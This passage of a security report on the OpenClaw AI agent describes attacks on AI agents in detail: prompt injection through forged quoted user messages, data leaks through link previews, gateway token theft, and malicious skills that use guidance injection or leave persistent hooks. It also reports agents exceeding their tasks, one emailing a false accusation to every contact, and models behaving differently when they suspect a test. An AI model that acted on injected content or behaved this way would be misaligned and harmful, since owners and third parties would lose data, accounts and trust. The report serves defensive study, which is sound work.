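The researchers also documented five attempts that failed:

- An agent would not post a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents. It also rejected instructions in an image, false claims that its safety settings were off, and more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags.
- An agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after the researcher called it a harmless exercise.
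- Jarvis had disclosed emails to a researcher but would not alter them by editing the mail server's stored files.
- Doug and Mira ignored an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts.
- Doug recognised a researcher's file requests as probing and warned Mira, which had complied. Both then agreed to be more careful.

Doug and Mira's refusal was less impressive than it looks, because they checked the claim through their owner's Discord account, one of the accounts the email described as stolen. If it had really been stolen, the thief would have given them the same reassurance.

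The agents did well against content that looked like an attack, such as encoded text and fake administrator tags, but worse against ordinary requests from people who had no right to make them. This matters for owners because attackers can easily make their requests sound ordinary.

Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates, and the study contains none. It is good evidence that these failures can happen in a working agent with real email and tools, because one success is enough to prove that. It can't show how often they would occur or whether Claude resists attacks better than Kimi. The impersonation and constitution attacks, for example, are documented only against Ash, which used Kimi. The refusals are also weak evidence of safety. Several researchers failed to impersonate an owner before one found the private-channel method, and the team did not record every failed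 attempt. The agents also had far more freedom than a careful owner would allow.

### Can injection be removed altogether?

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that prompt injection is a more fundamental problem than a failure to separate instructions from data. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which holds that whether information should be passed on depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and the conditions under which it is shared. For example, a doctor may send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

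Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should process the refund only if that is true. A defence that makes the agent disregard everything in emails would stop the fraud but also block every genuine approval. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would face this problem, because the claim of approval is a statement of fact, not an instruction.

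Their proof considers two situations, one with a real approval and one with a forged approval, that look identical to the agent. Let p be the probability that the agent acts on what it sees. The information is the same, so p is the same in both situations. The agent wrongly acts on the forgery with probability p and wrongly blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. These always add up to one:

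p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two error rates must therefore be 50% or more. The mathematics is simple, and the argument depends on how often an agent meets two such situations it can't tell apart.

The experiments suggest that models often struggle to decide correctly even when they have the information they need. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. One version falsely claimed that the assistant had authority to reply, and the other said only that an automated reply would be fine. Two of Meta's injection detectors, which saw only the emails, scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart, where guessing would score 0.5.

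The emails then went to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B still sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the false claim and 49.8% without it. The claim made little difference, and the main fault was that the model went beyond its task. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, did much worse, replying in 88.2% of cases with the claim and 85.1% without it. Training against obvious injections evidently didn't teach it when not to act.

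Stronger models resisted the original emails but not improved ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write attacks against an email assistant running on the same model and revise them after each failure. The original emails succeeded in 0.67% of cases. With up to three series of 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. Most often, the attacker invented an earlier message from the user and quoted it further down the thread, and the assistant believed the user had written it. Without changes, the best emails also succeeded 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

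An agent with better ways to check claims would do better. According to the paper's appendix, the proof doesn't apply if a trusted source can tell the agent whether an approval is real, because the two situations no longer look the same. For example, software could check a supposed quotation from the owner by looking for the original in the owner's sent mail. The agent could also ask the owner. The assistant in the experiment had orders not to, and the attacker knew its instructions, so the 96.7% result is for an unusually exposed agent.

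Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian answer that an attacker can invent endless kinds of claims, while each check covers only some of them. This is convincing for an agent that handles all of someone's correspondence, but less so for a single risky action. An owner can require confirmation for every payment, accepting that some honest requests will be delayed, and still let the agent accept lunch invitations without confirmation. The proof shows that the owner has to choose between errors in cases the agent can't check, but some errors do more harm than others.

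Clear limits also helped in their own tests. In one, a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted internal task and also to send a message to an outside contact, which the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. After the user stated that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. Sonnet 4.6 also carried out fewer of a sender's out-of-bounds requests when it had first seen several legitimate ones from that sender: 7.0%, compared with 29.9% without the history. An attacker could exploit this by behaving well at first and gradually asking for more.

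In December 2025, OpenAI described prompt injection as a persistent threat that was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

### How often attacks succeed

Models have become much harder to fool with known kinds of injection. The Decoder reports Anthropic's results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that gives the attacker up to 15 attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures from August 2026. OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model trained to find successful attacks, for its direct tests.

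| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, direct attacks | about 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 3.32% |
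| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI, indirect attacks | 2.94% |

The two companies' figures are not comparable because the tests and the number of attempts differ. In OpenAI's results, though, indirect attacks on Sol succeeded about 75 times as often as direct ones. This is a problem for always-on agents, which spend much of their time reading emails, web pages and tool results.

The table is only a rough guide to how the leading public models of December 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4) would perform, because all the models in it are older. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the model as its most robust yet on an external test of indirect injection, which suggests continued progress.

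Attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of zero in 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but by a common statistical rule of thumb, no successes in 129 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 3/129, or 2.3%.

Test results may also overstate how well the newest models resist hidden instructions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test could be warier of a planted email than it would be in an owner's inbox. Also, when Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, Anthropic has Opus 4.8 answer instead, so the owner may get a weaker model than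 the one they chose.

### Why a low rate still matters

Anyone who knows an agent's email address can keep writing to it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Take the 3.77% rate for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and suppose an attacker sends one email before each half-hourly heartbeat. That makes 48 attempts in a day:

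1 − (1 − 0.0377)⁴⁸ ≈ 0.84

The attacker's chance of succeeding would pass 50% after 19 emails and reach 84% within a day. At the 0.05% rate for direct attacks, the chance would be 2.4% after 48 messages and 39% after 1,000.

The formula can overstate an attacker's chance of success because real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula predicts near-certain success by the 200th attempt, but the measured rate was 78.6%, and 57.1% with safeguards. Some attacks evidently kept failing however often the tester repeated them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments, not the chance of a breach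 in everyday use. An ordinary scammer is likely to be less skilled than GPT-Red.

A skilled attacker can do better than the formula by learning from failures. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, where the attacker received detailed feedback on each attempt, the first email succeeded 61.4% of the time, and revision raised the total to 96.7%. An agent that explains its refusals to strangers gives attackers some of the same feedback, so owners have a good reason to make it ignore suspicious mail instead of replying.

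## Tool calls, the local gateway and the ways data leaves

An attacker who has steered the model can use whatever tools the owner has given it, so the possible harm depends on those tools. Some attackers can take over the gateway and use the same tools directly, without steering the model.

### Harm by tool

The most dangerous tool is the shell, which runs typed commands. An agent with shell access can do nearly everything its user account can do on that machine, such as installing software and reading or deleting private files. Removing other tools helps less than an owner might expect, because an agent without an email tool may still be able to send mail with a shell command.

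Accounts from February 2026 differ on whether OpenClaw asked its owner before running dangerous commands. In *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the security company depthfirst describes such a prompt as the default. MITRE (2026), the non-profit that publishes the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, listed deleting files, using credentials and sending data out among the actions that needed no approval. Owners can check their own settings to see whether OpenClaw will ask them first.

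File tools can leak, alter or destroy documents without any shell command. OpenClaw is meant to restrict these tools to permitted folders, but Suwansathit and colleagues describe eight advisories in which a file operation could reach outside them. The software had checked a file's apparent location before resolving its actual one.

The browser tool lets the agent click and type on websites. If the browser is logged in to the owner's bank or workplace, the agent acts there as the owner. Ten advisories in the February snapshot concerned flaws in the browser tool itself, six of them high-severity, and some involved a control connection that required no login. Suwansathit and colleagues consider unauthenticated access to the browser equivalent to taking over the whole agent.

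An agent needs passwords or access keys for the services it uses, and a thief who copies a key can use it from another computer even after the owner has switched the agent off. depthfirst gives keys for the payment service Stripe as an example of what an attacker could read. OpenClaw says it has since moved towards storing references to secrets, so that the secrets themselves don't end up in prompts, logs or transcripts. That makes a leaked transcript less harmful, but an attacker who controls the agent can still make it use the services.

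Messages an agent sends in its owner's name can harm other people, who have reason to trust those messages. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes a case in which hidden text on a web page leads the agent to read secrets and publish them on social media, with no human check. The security vendor's scenario is hypothetical but plausible, since in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, the agent Ash emailed a made-up accusation to its entire contact list.

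### The command filter

An owner can restrict shell commands with an allowlist. Before a command runs, OpenClaw's filter parses its text to identify the program and options, then checks them against the list. If the command passes, the shell interprets the same text by its own rules. When the two interpretations differ, the shell runs a different command from the one the filter approved.

Differences arise easily because shells allow the same command to be written in many ways. Some programs can also start other programs, so a familiar name at the start of a command doesn't determine what will run.

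Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 77 of OpenClaw's 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026 to this filter, up from 46 in their February snapshot. They examined three flaws that the developers fixed as separate bugs between February 22 and 24. In one, the filter misread how the shell would put the text together. In another, it identified the wrong program, and in the third, it missed an option it should have blocked.

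The flaw involving the wrong program could also broaden the permanent approvals that OpenClaw lets owners give to commands. An owner who approved a harmless command this way could end up allowing any command that the same program could start.

The developers fixed all three flaws, but Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a longer list of forbidden text won't solve the underlying problem. They recommend a filter that works out what the shell will do. That would help, but the filter would have to match the behaviour of every shell and program on the owner's machine. In April the developers patched another mismatch between what the filter checked and what the shell ran, CVE-2026-44115. ClawSpiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) lists its severity as 8.8 out of 10.

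Refusing every command that the filter can't fully interpret is safer but blocks some legitimate work. Even a perfect filter could establish only what a command does, not its purpose. Copying a folder to another server may be a backup or a theft, and the two commands may differ only in their destination.

### How data leaves

A steered agent can use ordinary tools for exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. It can email a file, post it in a chat or upload it. It can also request a web address that contains the data, which is harder to notice because agents routinely fetch web pages.

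Even after an owner removes the web tool, the agent can leak data through its replies. An attacker can instruct the model to write a link with private data in the address. If the owner clicks the link, the browser sends the whole address to the attacker's server.

Many messaging apps remove the need for a click. When a message contains a link, the app fetches the page to show a title and a picture under the message. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains how this completes the theft:

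1. The agent reads a web page or other content that contains hidden instructions.
2. It writes a reply with a link to the attacker's site and adds private data to the address.
3. The messaging app requests that address to build the preview.
4. The attacker reads the data in the site's log.

The data leaves before the owner decides whether to trust the link. Network restrictions on the agent's computer may not prevent this, because the preview request doesn't have to come from that computer. PromptArmor logged preview requests from Slack's and Telegram's automated fetchers.

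The security researcher Johann Rehberger warned of this risk before OpenClaw existed, and pointed out that apps posting to Slack could turn off previews for their own messages (Willison, 2024, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*).

PromptArmor, a security company, found that OpenClaw was vulnerable on Telegram with default settings. It also ran a public test page that recorded preview requests and let visitors report which agent had caused them. According to Rankiteo's *Telegram, Microsoft and Slack*, the most frequent combination of app and agent was Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, followed by Discord with OpenClaw and Slack with Cursor's bot. Claude in Slack and OpenClaw on WhatsApp appeared less vulnerable. These rankings depend on which products the visitors happened to use, so they are a poor guide to how likely each combination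 is to leak data.

OpenClaw's developers have dealt with link previews more thoroughly on Slack than on Telegram. In May 2026 they added a setting that suppresses Slack previews for the agent's messages, according to the release notes for *npm openclaw 2026.5.12-beta.1*. Slack previews are now off unless the owner turns them on. Telegram previews were still on by default in August 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Telegram* documentation, although the owner can disable them. For most owners a thumbnail is hardly worth the risk. Disabling previews does not stop the agent from writing a malicious link, which the owner could still click.

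### Control interfaces open to the internet

Attacks on the gateway can succeed no matter how well the model resists injection, because an attacker logged in as the owner can give the agent orders directly. The gateway accounts for 121 of the 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues counted, more than any other part of OpenClaw. Seven were critical and 47 were high severity.

The gateway's control interface is a web page where the owner chats with the agent and changes its settings. Like the rest of the gateway, it is local by default. For remote use, OpenClaw recommends an encrypted tunnel, which gives the owner access without opening the interface to everyone else. Many owners instead put the interface directly on the internet.

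MITRE reports that a security researcher found hundreds of these interfaces in January 2026 and could read credentials for connected applications in OpenClaw's configuration file. By typing requests into the chat window, the researcher also got the agent to use its skills and obtained root access (full administrative rights) inside its container. The design wrongly assumed that anyone who could open the interface was entitled to use it, which is roughly true when only the owner can reach a program but not when it is a public web page.

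An update cannot take an owner's interface off the internet, but the developers did tighten the login rules. According to the release notes for *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, gateways behind a trusted proxy now require direct local callers to provide the configured token, a long secret string that works like a password. Previously, the gateway accepted these callers automatically. The change matters on servers where a proxy makes outside requests look local.

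Several companies have counted the gateways reachable from the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives a count for the end of January, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports one from the security company SecurityScorecard. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) cites Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected devices.

| Date (2026) | Who counted | Reachable installations |
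|---|---|---|
| January 31 | Censys | 21,639 |
| February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 |
| May | Shodan | about 65,000 |
| May | ZoomEye | about 180,000 |

The table doesn't show a reliable trend. The two May counts differ by a factor of almost three, so the result depends heavily on the counting method. Censys searched for pages titled with the older names Moltbot and Clawdbot, and would have missed any that already used the new name. The 245,000 in ClawSpiral's headline is exactly the sum of the two May counts, which probably include many of the same servers.

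A reachable gateway may also require a password, so these figures are not counts of agents that anyone could control. SecurityScorecard judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable, and linked 549 of them to earlier breach activity. SANS Internet Storm Center reports that a decoy server received 52 requests mentioning OpenClaw or other AI services between March 10 and April 13. This small number of requests to one server shows that attackers were scanning for targets, but not that any attack succeeded.

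### The one-click takeover, CVE-2026-25253

On February 1, 2026, depthfirst published a flaw that attackers could exploit once an owner visited a malicious web page, even if the gateway was kept off the internet.

OpenClaw's control interface could take a gateway address from a link. It saved the address and immediately connected, sending the owner's token. The developers had assumed that the owner wanted to use any address in a link. An attacker could supply the address of their own server and collect the token.

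An attacker with a stolen token could take over a gateway on the public internet, but needed a second flaw to reach one on a private laptop. Browsers generally restrict how a website can interact with other sites or with programs on the visitor's computer. They don't apply the same restriction to WebSockets, the long-lived connections that OpenClaw uses, so the receiving program has to check which site a connection comes from. OpenClaw's gateway didn't do this, so the malicious page could use the owner's browser to reach the local gateway and log in with the stolen token. GitLab confirms that gateways accepting only local connections were vulnerable.

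The token that let the attacker use the agent also gave them administrator rights, including the right to change OpenClaw's safety settings. In depthfirst's demonstration, the page turned off the confirmation prompts, moved commands out of the container and ran a command on the owner's computer. It did this within milliseconds of loading, without breaking the sandbox.

INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 in its entry *CVE-2026-25253* (2026). Version 2026.1.29 fixed it, and the interface now requires confirmation before it connects to a new gateway. depthfirst also advised owners to replace any token that might have leaked, because the update doesn't invalidate stolen tokens.

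Suwansathit and colleagues piece together a similar route that starts with the model's output. A tool call could name an attacker's server as the gateway, and the software would send the token there. The attacker could then use the token to add programs to the list of approved commands and run them. Each step had looked tolerable to someone working on one part of the program, but together they gave the attacker control of the computer. The developers responded by limiting the addresses a tool call can use and blocking changes to the approval rules through that route.

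### ClawJacked

On February 26, 2026, less than four weeks after depthfirst's report, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) showed that a web page could still take over a local gateway. In this attack, known as ClawJacked, the page guessed the owner's password, so it didn't need a stolen token.

OpenClaw's developers assumed that a connection from the machine running the gateway came from a program the owner trusted. That is reasonable for OpenClaw's own desktop app, but a web page in the owner's browser also connects from that machine. Because of this assumption, the gateway did not limit or log failed password attempts from local connections, and it approved new devices from the same machine without asking the owner.

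In Oasis Security's tests, a web page could try hundreds of passwords a second. After guessing correctly, it registered as a trusted device with administrator rights. It could then give the agent orders, read the configuration and logs, and list the owner's connected devices. The researchers demonstrated the attack from start to finish, and the owner would have seen nothing unusual.

The severity of the flaw depended on the owner's password. At 500 guesses a second, trying a list of 100,000 likely passwords takes 200 seconds. A random password of 12 letters and digits has 62¹² possible values, about 3.2 × 10²¹, and trying them all at that speed would take about 200 billion years. A long random token was similarly safe from guessing. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) therefore calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". This is fair, though many people choose passwords they can remember, and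 the missing limit on guesses mattered most for them.

The project's developers, mostly volunteers, released a fix (version 2026.2.25) within 24 hours of the report, but owners still had to install the update.

### Local trust after ClawJacked

Paperclip, a platform for managing AI agents, was built on the same assumption. Its local mode treated every request to the machine's own address as coming from an administrator. In August 2026, SC Media's *Paperclip authorization bug exploited, leads to control plane takeover* described how a web page could exploit this through DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a program on the visitor's machine as part of the attacker's website. The page could then import a malicious agent configuration and run commands. This flaw has a severity of 9.6. A separate flaw, rated 10, let attackers take over any affected Paperclip server they could reach.

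NVIDIA's NemoClaw, the sandboxed version of OpenClaw, had a related problem. It can run the model on the owner's computer through a program called Ollama. Ollama normally listens only for local connections, which a sandboxed agent can't make, so NemoClaw had it listen on every network connection. Itach and Luz (2026) explain in *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* that Ollama had no login, that the new setting also disabled one of its two checks against malicious web pages, and that DNS rebinding defeated the other.

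A page could then add an instruction to every conversation by changing the template that turns the conversation into text for the model. OpenClaw would send the correct messages, but the model would also read the attacker's words, and neither the agent nor its owner would see the change. Other devices on the same network could reach Ollama without any browser trick. By August 25, NVIDIA had released a fix for macOS and Linux but not for Windows, according to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026).

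OpenClaw itself seems to have fewer glaring faults than it did in the winter. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported in September that an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits had confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. The developers fixed all those that needed action in versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33. The lack of critical flaws is encouraging, though the account comes from OpenClaw's own summary and one audit can't find everything.

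Some of the audit's findings resemble the older bugs. In several cases the software checked one thing and then acted on another, much as the command filter had. In others, a running task could still use access that the owner had withdrawn. This is a particular problem when tasks can run for many hours, because the owner may think they have stopped the agent when the withdrawal only affects its next task.

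### What a patch can't remove

A patch could stop ClawJacked because the gateway wasn't meant to let web pages guess passwords. If an injected email causes the agent to forward the inbox, however, there may be no bug to fix, because the email tool sent mail as its developers intended and the owner wanted an agent that could do so.

OpenClaw makes this distinction when it handles security reports. Steinberger writes in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that the project received 1,309 reports between January 10 and April 30, 2026. It published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it closed 95. His examples of invalid reports include complaints that the agent runs commands and that someone who already has the access token can misuse it.

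This is a sensible way to run a bug tracker, since developers can't fix a feature by treating it as a mistake, but a report that is invalid in this sense can still describe a real danger to owners. The figures also reflect the project's decisions about reports on its own software, so they aren't an independent measure of how many had merit.

Steinberger applies the same reasoning to the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. He objects that they gave the agents administrator rights, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users would get. He says OpenClaw is for one trusted person per agent, and that sharing an agent means sharing its tools. This is a good answer to the cases in which agents obeyed other people in a shared chat, but a weaker one to indirect injection, which also works against an agent with a single user.

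Link previews are harder to classify. The agent is allowed to write links and Telegram is allowed to fetch them, so data can leak without either program malfunctioning. A safer default setting would prevent the leak that happens without a click, though it wouldn't fix a bug in the usual sense.

A sandbox also can't prevent all harm from permitted tools. It can keep a hijacked agent away from the rest of the owner's computer, but Itach and Luz point out that companies often give agents access to shared code, cloud services and internal chats. An agent with permission to change a company's code can insert a security hole even if its sandbox works perfectly.

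## How malicious third-party skills work

An owner can restrict who may message an agent and still let a stranger in by installing a skill that the stranger wrote.

### Why a skill is riskier than a package

Programmers routinely install packages of ready-made code from public libraries such as npm and PyPI, where attackers have planted malicious packages for years. A malicious package usually runs when someone installs it or when a program loads it. A skill can contain the same code, but it also contains written instructions for the model.

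*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent loads a skill. When a session starts, the agent reads the skill's name and description. It reads the full instructions when a request matches the description, and runs the scripts when the instructions call for them. An attacker can write a description that leads the agent to choose the skill, instructions that change what the agent does, or scripts that attack the computer.

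A skill's instructions enter the context window with the owner's authority, because the owner wanted the agent to follow them. In contrast, OpenClaw labels a fetched web page as untrusted. A skill's scripts run with the agent's privileges, so they can reach the same files and passwords. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, adds that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to.

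Harmful steps are also easier to disguise inside a task. Guo and colleagues point out that stealing credentials can look like setting up a login, and collecting files can look like gathering context. Legitimate skills also set up logins and gather context, so the agent and its owner have no obvious reason to object.

Most of the malicious skills from early 2026 were crude. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) notes that many had the harmful command in plain view in the first paragraph. With the subtlest attacks, however, reading a skill before use no longer shows what it will do, because the result depends on how the model interprets the text. The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly made this argument about skills in general in The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*.

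### The fake Yahoo Finance skill

In early February 2026, OpenClaw's marketplace, ClawHub, offered a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that was a lure for malware. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) traces the infection from start to finish. VirusTotal is a Google service that checks files with many antivirus engines.

The skill contained almost no code. Its instructions listed a helper program that the user supposedly had to install first, with separate directions for Windows and macOS. The program's name made it sound like part of OpenClaw.

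On Windows, the user downloaded a password-protected archive from GitHub, opened it with the password given in the instructions, and ran the program inside. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) explains that the password was there to stop automated scanners from looking inside the archive. When VirusTotal scanned the extracted program, several engines recognised it as malware.

On macOS, the instructions led to a page on a text-sharing site with a command to paste into the terminal. The attacker had encoded part of the command, so a reader couldn't easily see what it did. The command fetched a script from the attacker's server, and the script downloaded and started the final program. Koi found that the script also removed the marker macOS uses to decide which downloaded files need a security check.

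The final program was a version of Atomic Stealer, which collects saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. According to Koi, criminals can rent it on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month, so the attacker didn't need to know how to write malware.

Sixteen antivirus engines flagged the final macOS program, but none flagged the skill. The skill's own files were harmless, and the malware arrived only when someone followed the skill's directions.

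An agent with shell access could run the installation itself. Otherwise, it could pass the false requirement on to its owner. A person who would ignore a download link in a stranger's email may trust the same link when their own assistant says that a component is missing. O'Reilly warned that an attacker who controls a skill gains "a trusted voice".

### ClawHavoc

The Yahoo Finance skill was part of a campaign that the security company Koi named ClawHavoc. OpenSourceMalware dates a first group of 28 malicious skills to January 27–29, 2026, and a much larger group to January 31 to February 2. It lists 386 skills in all, 354 of them from a single ClawHub account.

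Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Koi, checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and found that 341 were malicious. Of those, 335 appeared to belong to one campaign. By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones.

The attackers mostly repeated one trick under different names. Koi counted 111 skills for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube and 34 for the betting site Polymarket. Many were copies of one another with a few random characters added to the end of the name. Another 29 used misspellings or variants of "clawhub" to catch people looking for the marketplace's own command-line tool. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, OpenClaw's repeated name changes added to the confusion.

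The main account's skills had almost 7,000 downloads, according to OpenSourceMalware, and some were among the most popular on ClawHub. The number of victims may have been much lower, because not everyone who downloads a skill follows its instructions, and ClawHub's download counter was easy to manipulate.

OpenSourceMalware contacted ClawHub's administrators and Steinberger several times. In early February, ClawHub had deleted the main account, but most of the skills were still available in the project's public GitHub repository. ClawHub then began screening skills with VirusTotal and its own scanner, ClawScan.

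### A download count anyone could raise

Shortly before ClawHavoc became public, O'Reilly showed how easily a malicious skill could look popular. He published a harmless skill called "What Would Elon Do", according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. The marketplace didn't limit repeated downloads or check who was making them, so he kept requesting the file until the download counter passed 4,000. Developers in seven countries then downloaded it.

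Prompt Risk DB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill* describes a case in which someone used the skill with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The skill's main instructions led Claude Code to a second file, which contained an instruction to run a command. O'Reilly had registered a web address that looked like the marketplace's, and when Claude Code asked the user for permission to run the command, the user approved. The command only contacted O'Reilly's server and displayed a warning about skills.

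O'Reilly blames habit, saying that people who see the same permission question all day stop reading it. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of habit from that of a convincing address.

*Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, later described another way to inflate the download count. By then, ClawHub limited repeated downloads through its normal route, but Silverfort's researchers found an exposed internal function that bypassed the limit. According to VPN Central's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts and push a malicious skill*, a high count made both people and OpenClaw agents more likely to choose a skill. An agent could therefore install a malicious skill with a faked count without the computer's owner ever seeing the skill's page.

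### Skills that work and also steal

Some malicious skills work as advertised. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes one that looks up odds on Polymarket. The attacker hid a call among more than 460 lines of working code in the skill's main file. The call opened a remote connection that gave the attacker a live terminal for typing commands on the owner's computer. It ran as soon as the agent loaded the file, even if only to read the help text.

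A weather skill fetched a real forecast but also sent the attacker the file where OpenClaw users typically keep their access keys. The attacker could then use the victim's paid AI accounts.

Another weather skill included a command that showed the forecast for London and then tried to add the attacker's login key to the computer. The key would let the attacker log in later without using the agent, but only if the computer accepted remote logins and the attacker could reach it. If the attempt failed, the user saw only the forecast and no error message.

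Trying out a skill is therefore a poor test of whether it is safe. These owners would have received correct odds and forecasts.

### The skills Unit 42 found in spring 2026

ClawHub's new screening removed or marked the early skills but didn't stop the attacks. In June 2026, Unit 42 reported five malicious skills that were still available at some point between February and May.

Two skills posed as assistants for TradingView, a site for following financial markets. They used the same false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, but with a new server and different macOS malware. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other, even though hundreds of earlier skills had used the same trick.

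A third skill used ClawHavoc's old server. Its author put the harmful command at the start of a text file and added 22 megabytes of filler after it. Many scanners skip very large files to save time. The security company JFrog exposed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May.

The other two skills made money from the agent's behaviour without installing malware. "money-radar" offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's website before answering any financial question, and always to use the links on that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time without updating the skill, so someone who read the skill before installing it couldn't know what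 it would recommend later.

The "letssendit" skill contained instructions for agents to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token. The operator planned to buy first, at the lowest price. Outside buyers might then mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, and the operator could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 calls this a pump-and-dump scheme run through AI agents. It describes the scheme's design but doesn't say how many agents joined or how much anyone lost.

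OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five is a small number for a marketplace of that size, but the skills show that a familiar attack could still pass the scanners three months after ClawHavoc.

### Changes that outlast a skill

Deleting a skill doesn't always undo what it did. VirusTotal found a skill called "devinism", which its author presented as the first AI religion and a harmless demonstration. Its installer added reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, which OpenClaw loads in every session, and these reminders could remain after the owner deleted the skill. An attacker could use the same method to tell the agent never to ask for confirmation.

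Guo and colleagues describe a similar skill whose setup script added a hook to Claude Code's settings. A hook is a command that software runs automatically at a certain point. This one made every new session fetch and run code from the attacker's server, even if the user never used the skill again. According to Unit 42, some of the fake updaters in the ClawHavoc period created a scheduled job for the same purpose. Another skill used the heartbeat to contact its author's server every four hours and contained text urging agents to spread it.

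### Trojan's Whisper

A skill can use OpenClaw's hooks to add text to the context window before the owner's first message. The feature has legitimate uses. *Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports 134 popular skills that used these hooks, including one with 221,000 downloads that adjusts the agent's behaviour to its owner's habits.

In March 2026, researchers tested whether an attacker could use this early text to change how an agent understands ordinary requests. In this attack, which they call guidance injection, the text presents a harmful action as normal good practice without ordering the agent to do anything. The agent then applies that idea when the owner later makes a vague request.

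In one example, the skill's guidance describes the hidden folders where version control tools keep a project's full history as temporary files that are safe to delete. Nothing happens until the owner asks the agent to free disk space. The agent then deletes the folders, and the project's history is lost unless a copy exists elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues wrote the guidance to sound official, mixed the harmful parts with accurate technical advice, and encouraged the agent to act without asking. They used Claude Sonnet to generate each skill and revise it until it satisfied two evaluators. One predicted whether an agent would follow the guidance, and the other played a security reviewer looking for signs of malice.

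The result was 26 skills:

- 10 high-risk skills tried to make the agent take a harmful action, such as collecting passwords.
- 8 medium-risk skills tried to make it give unsafe advice.
- 8 low-risk skills tried to insert advertising or similar content into its answers.

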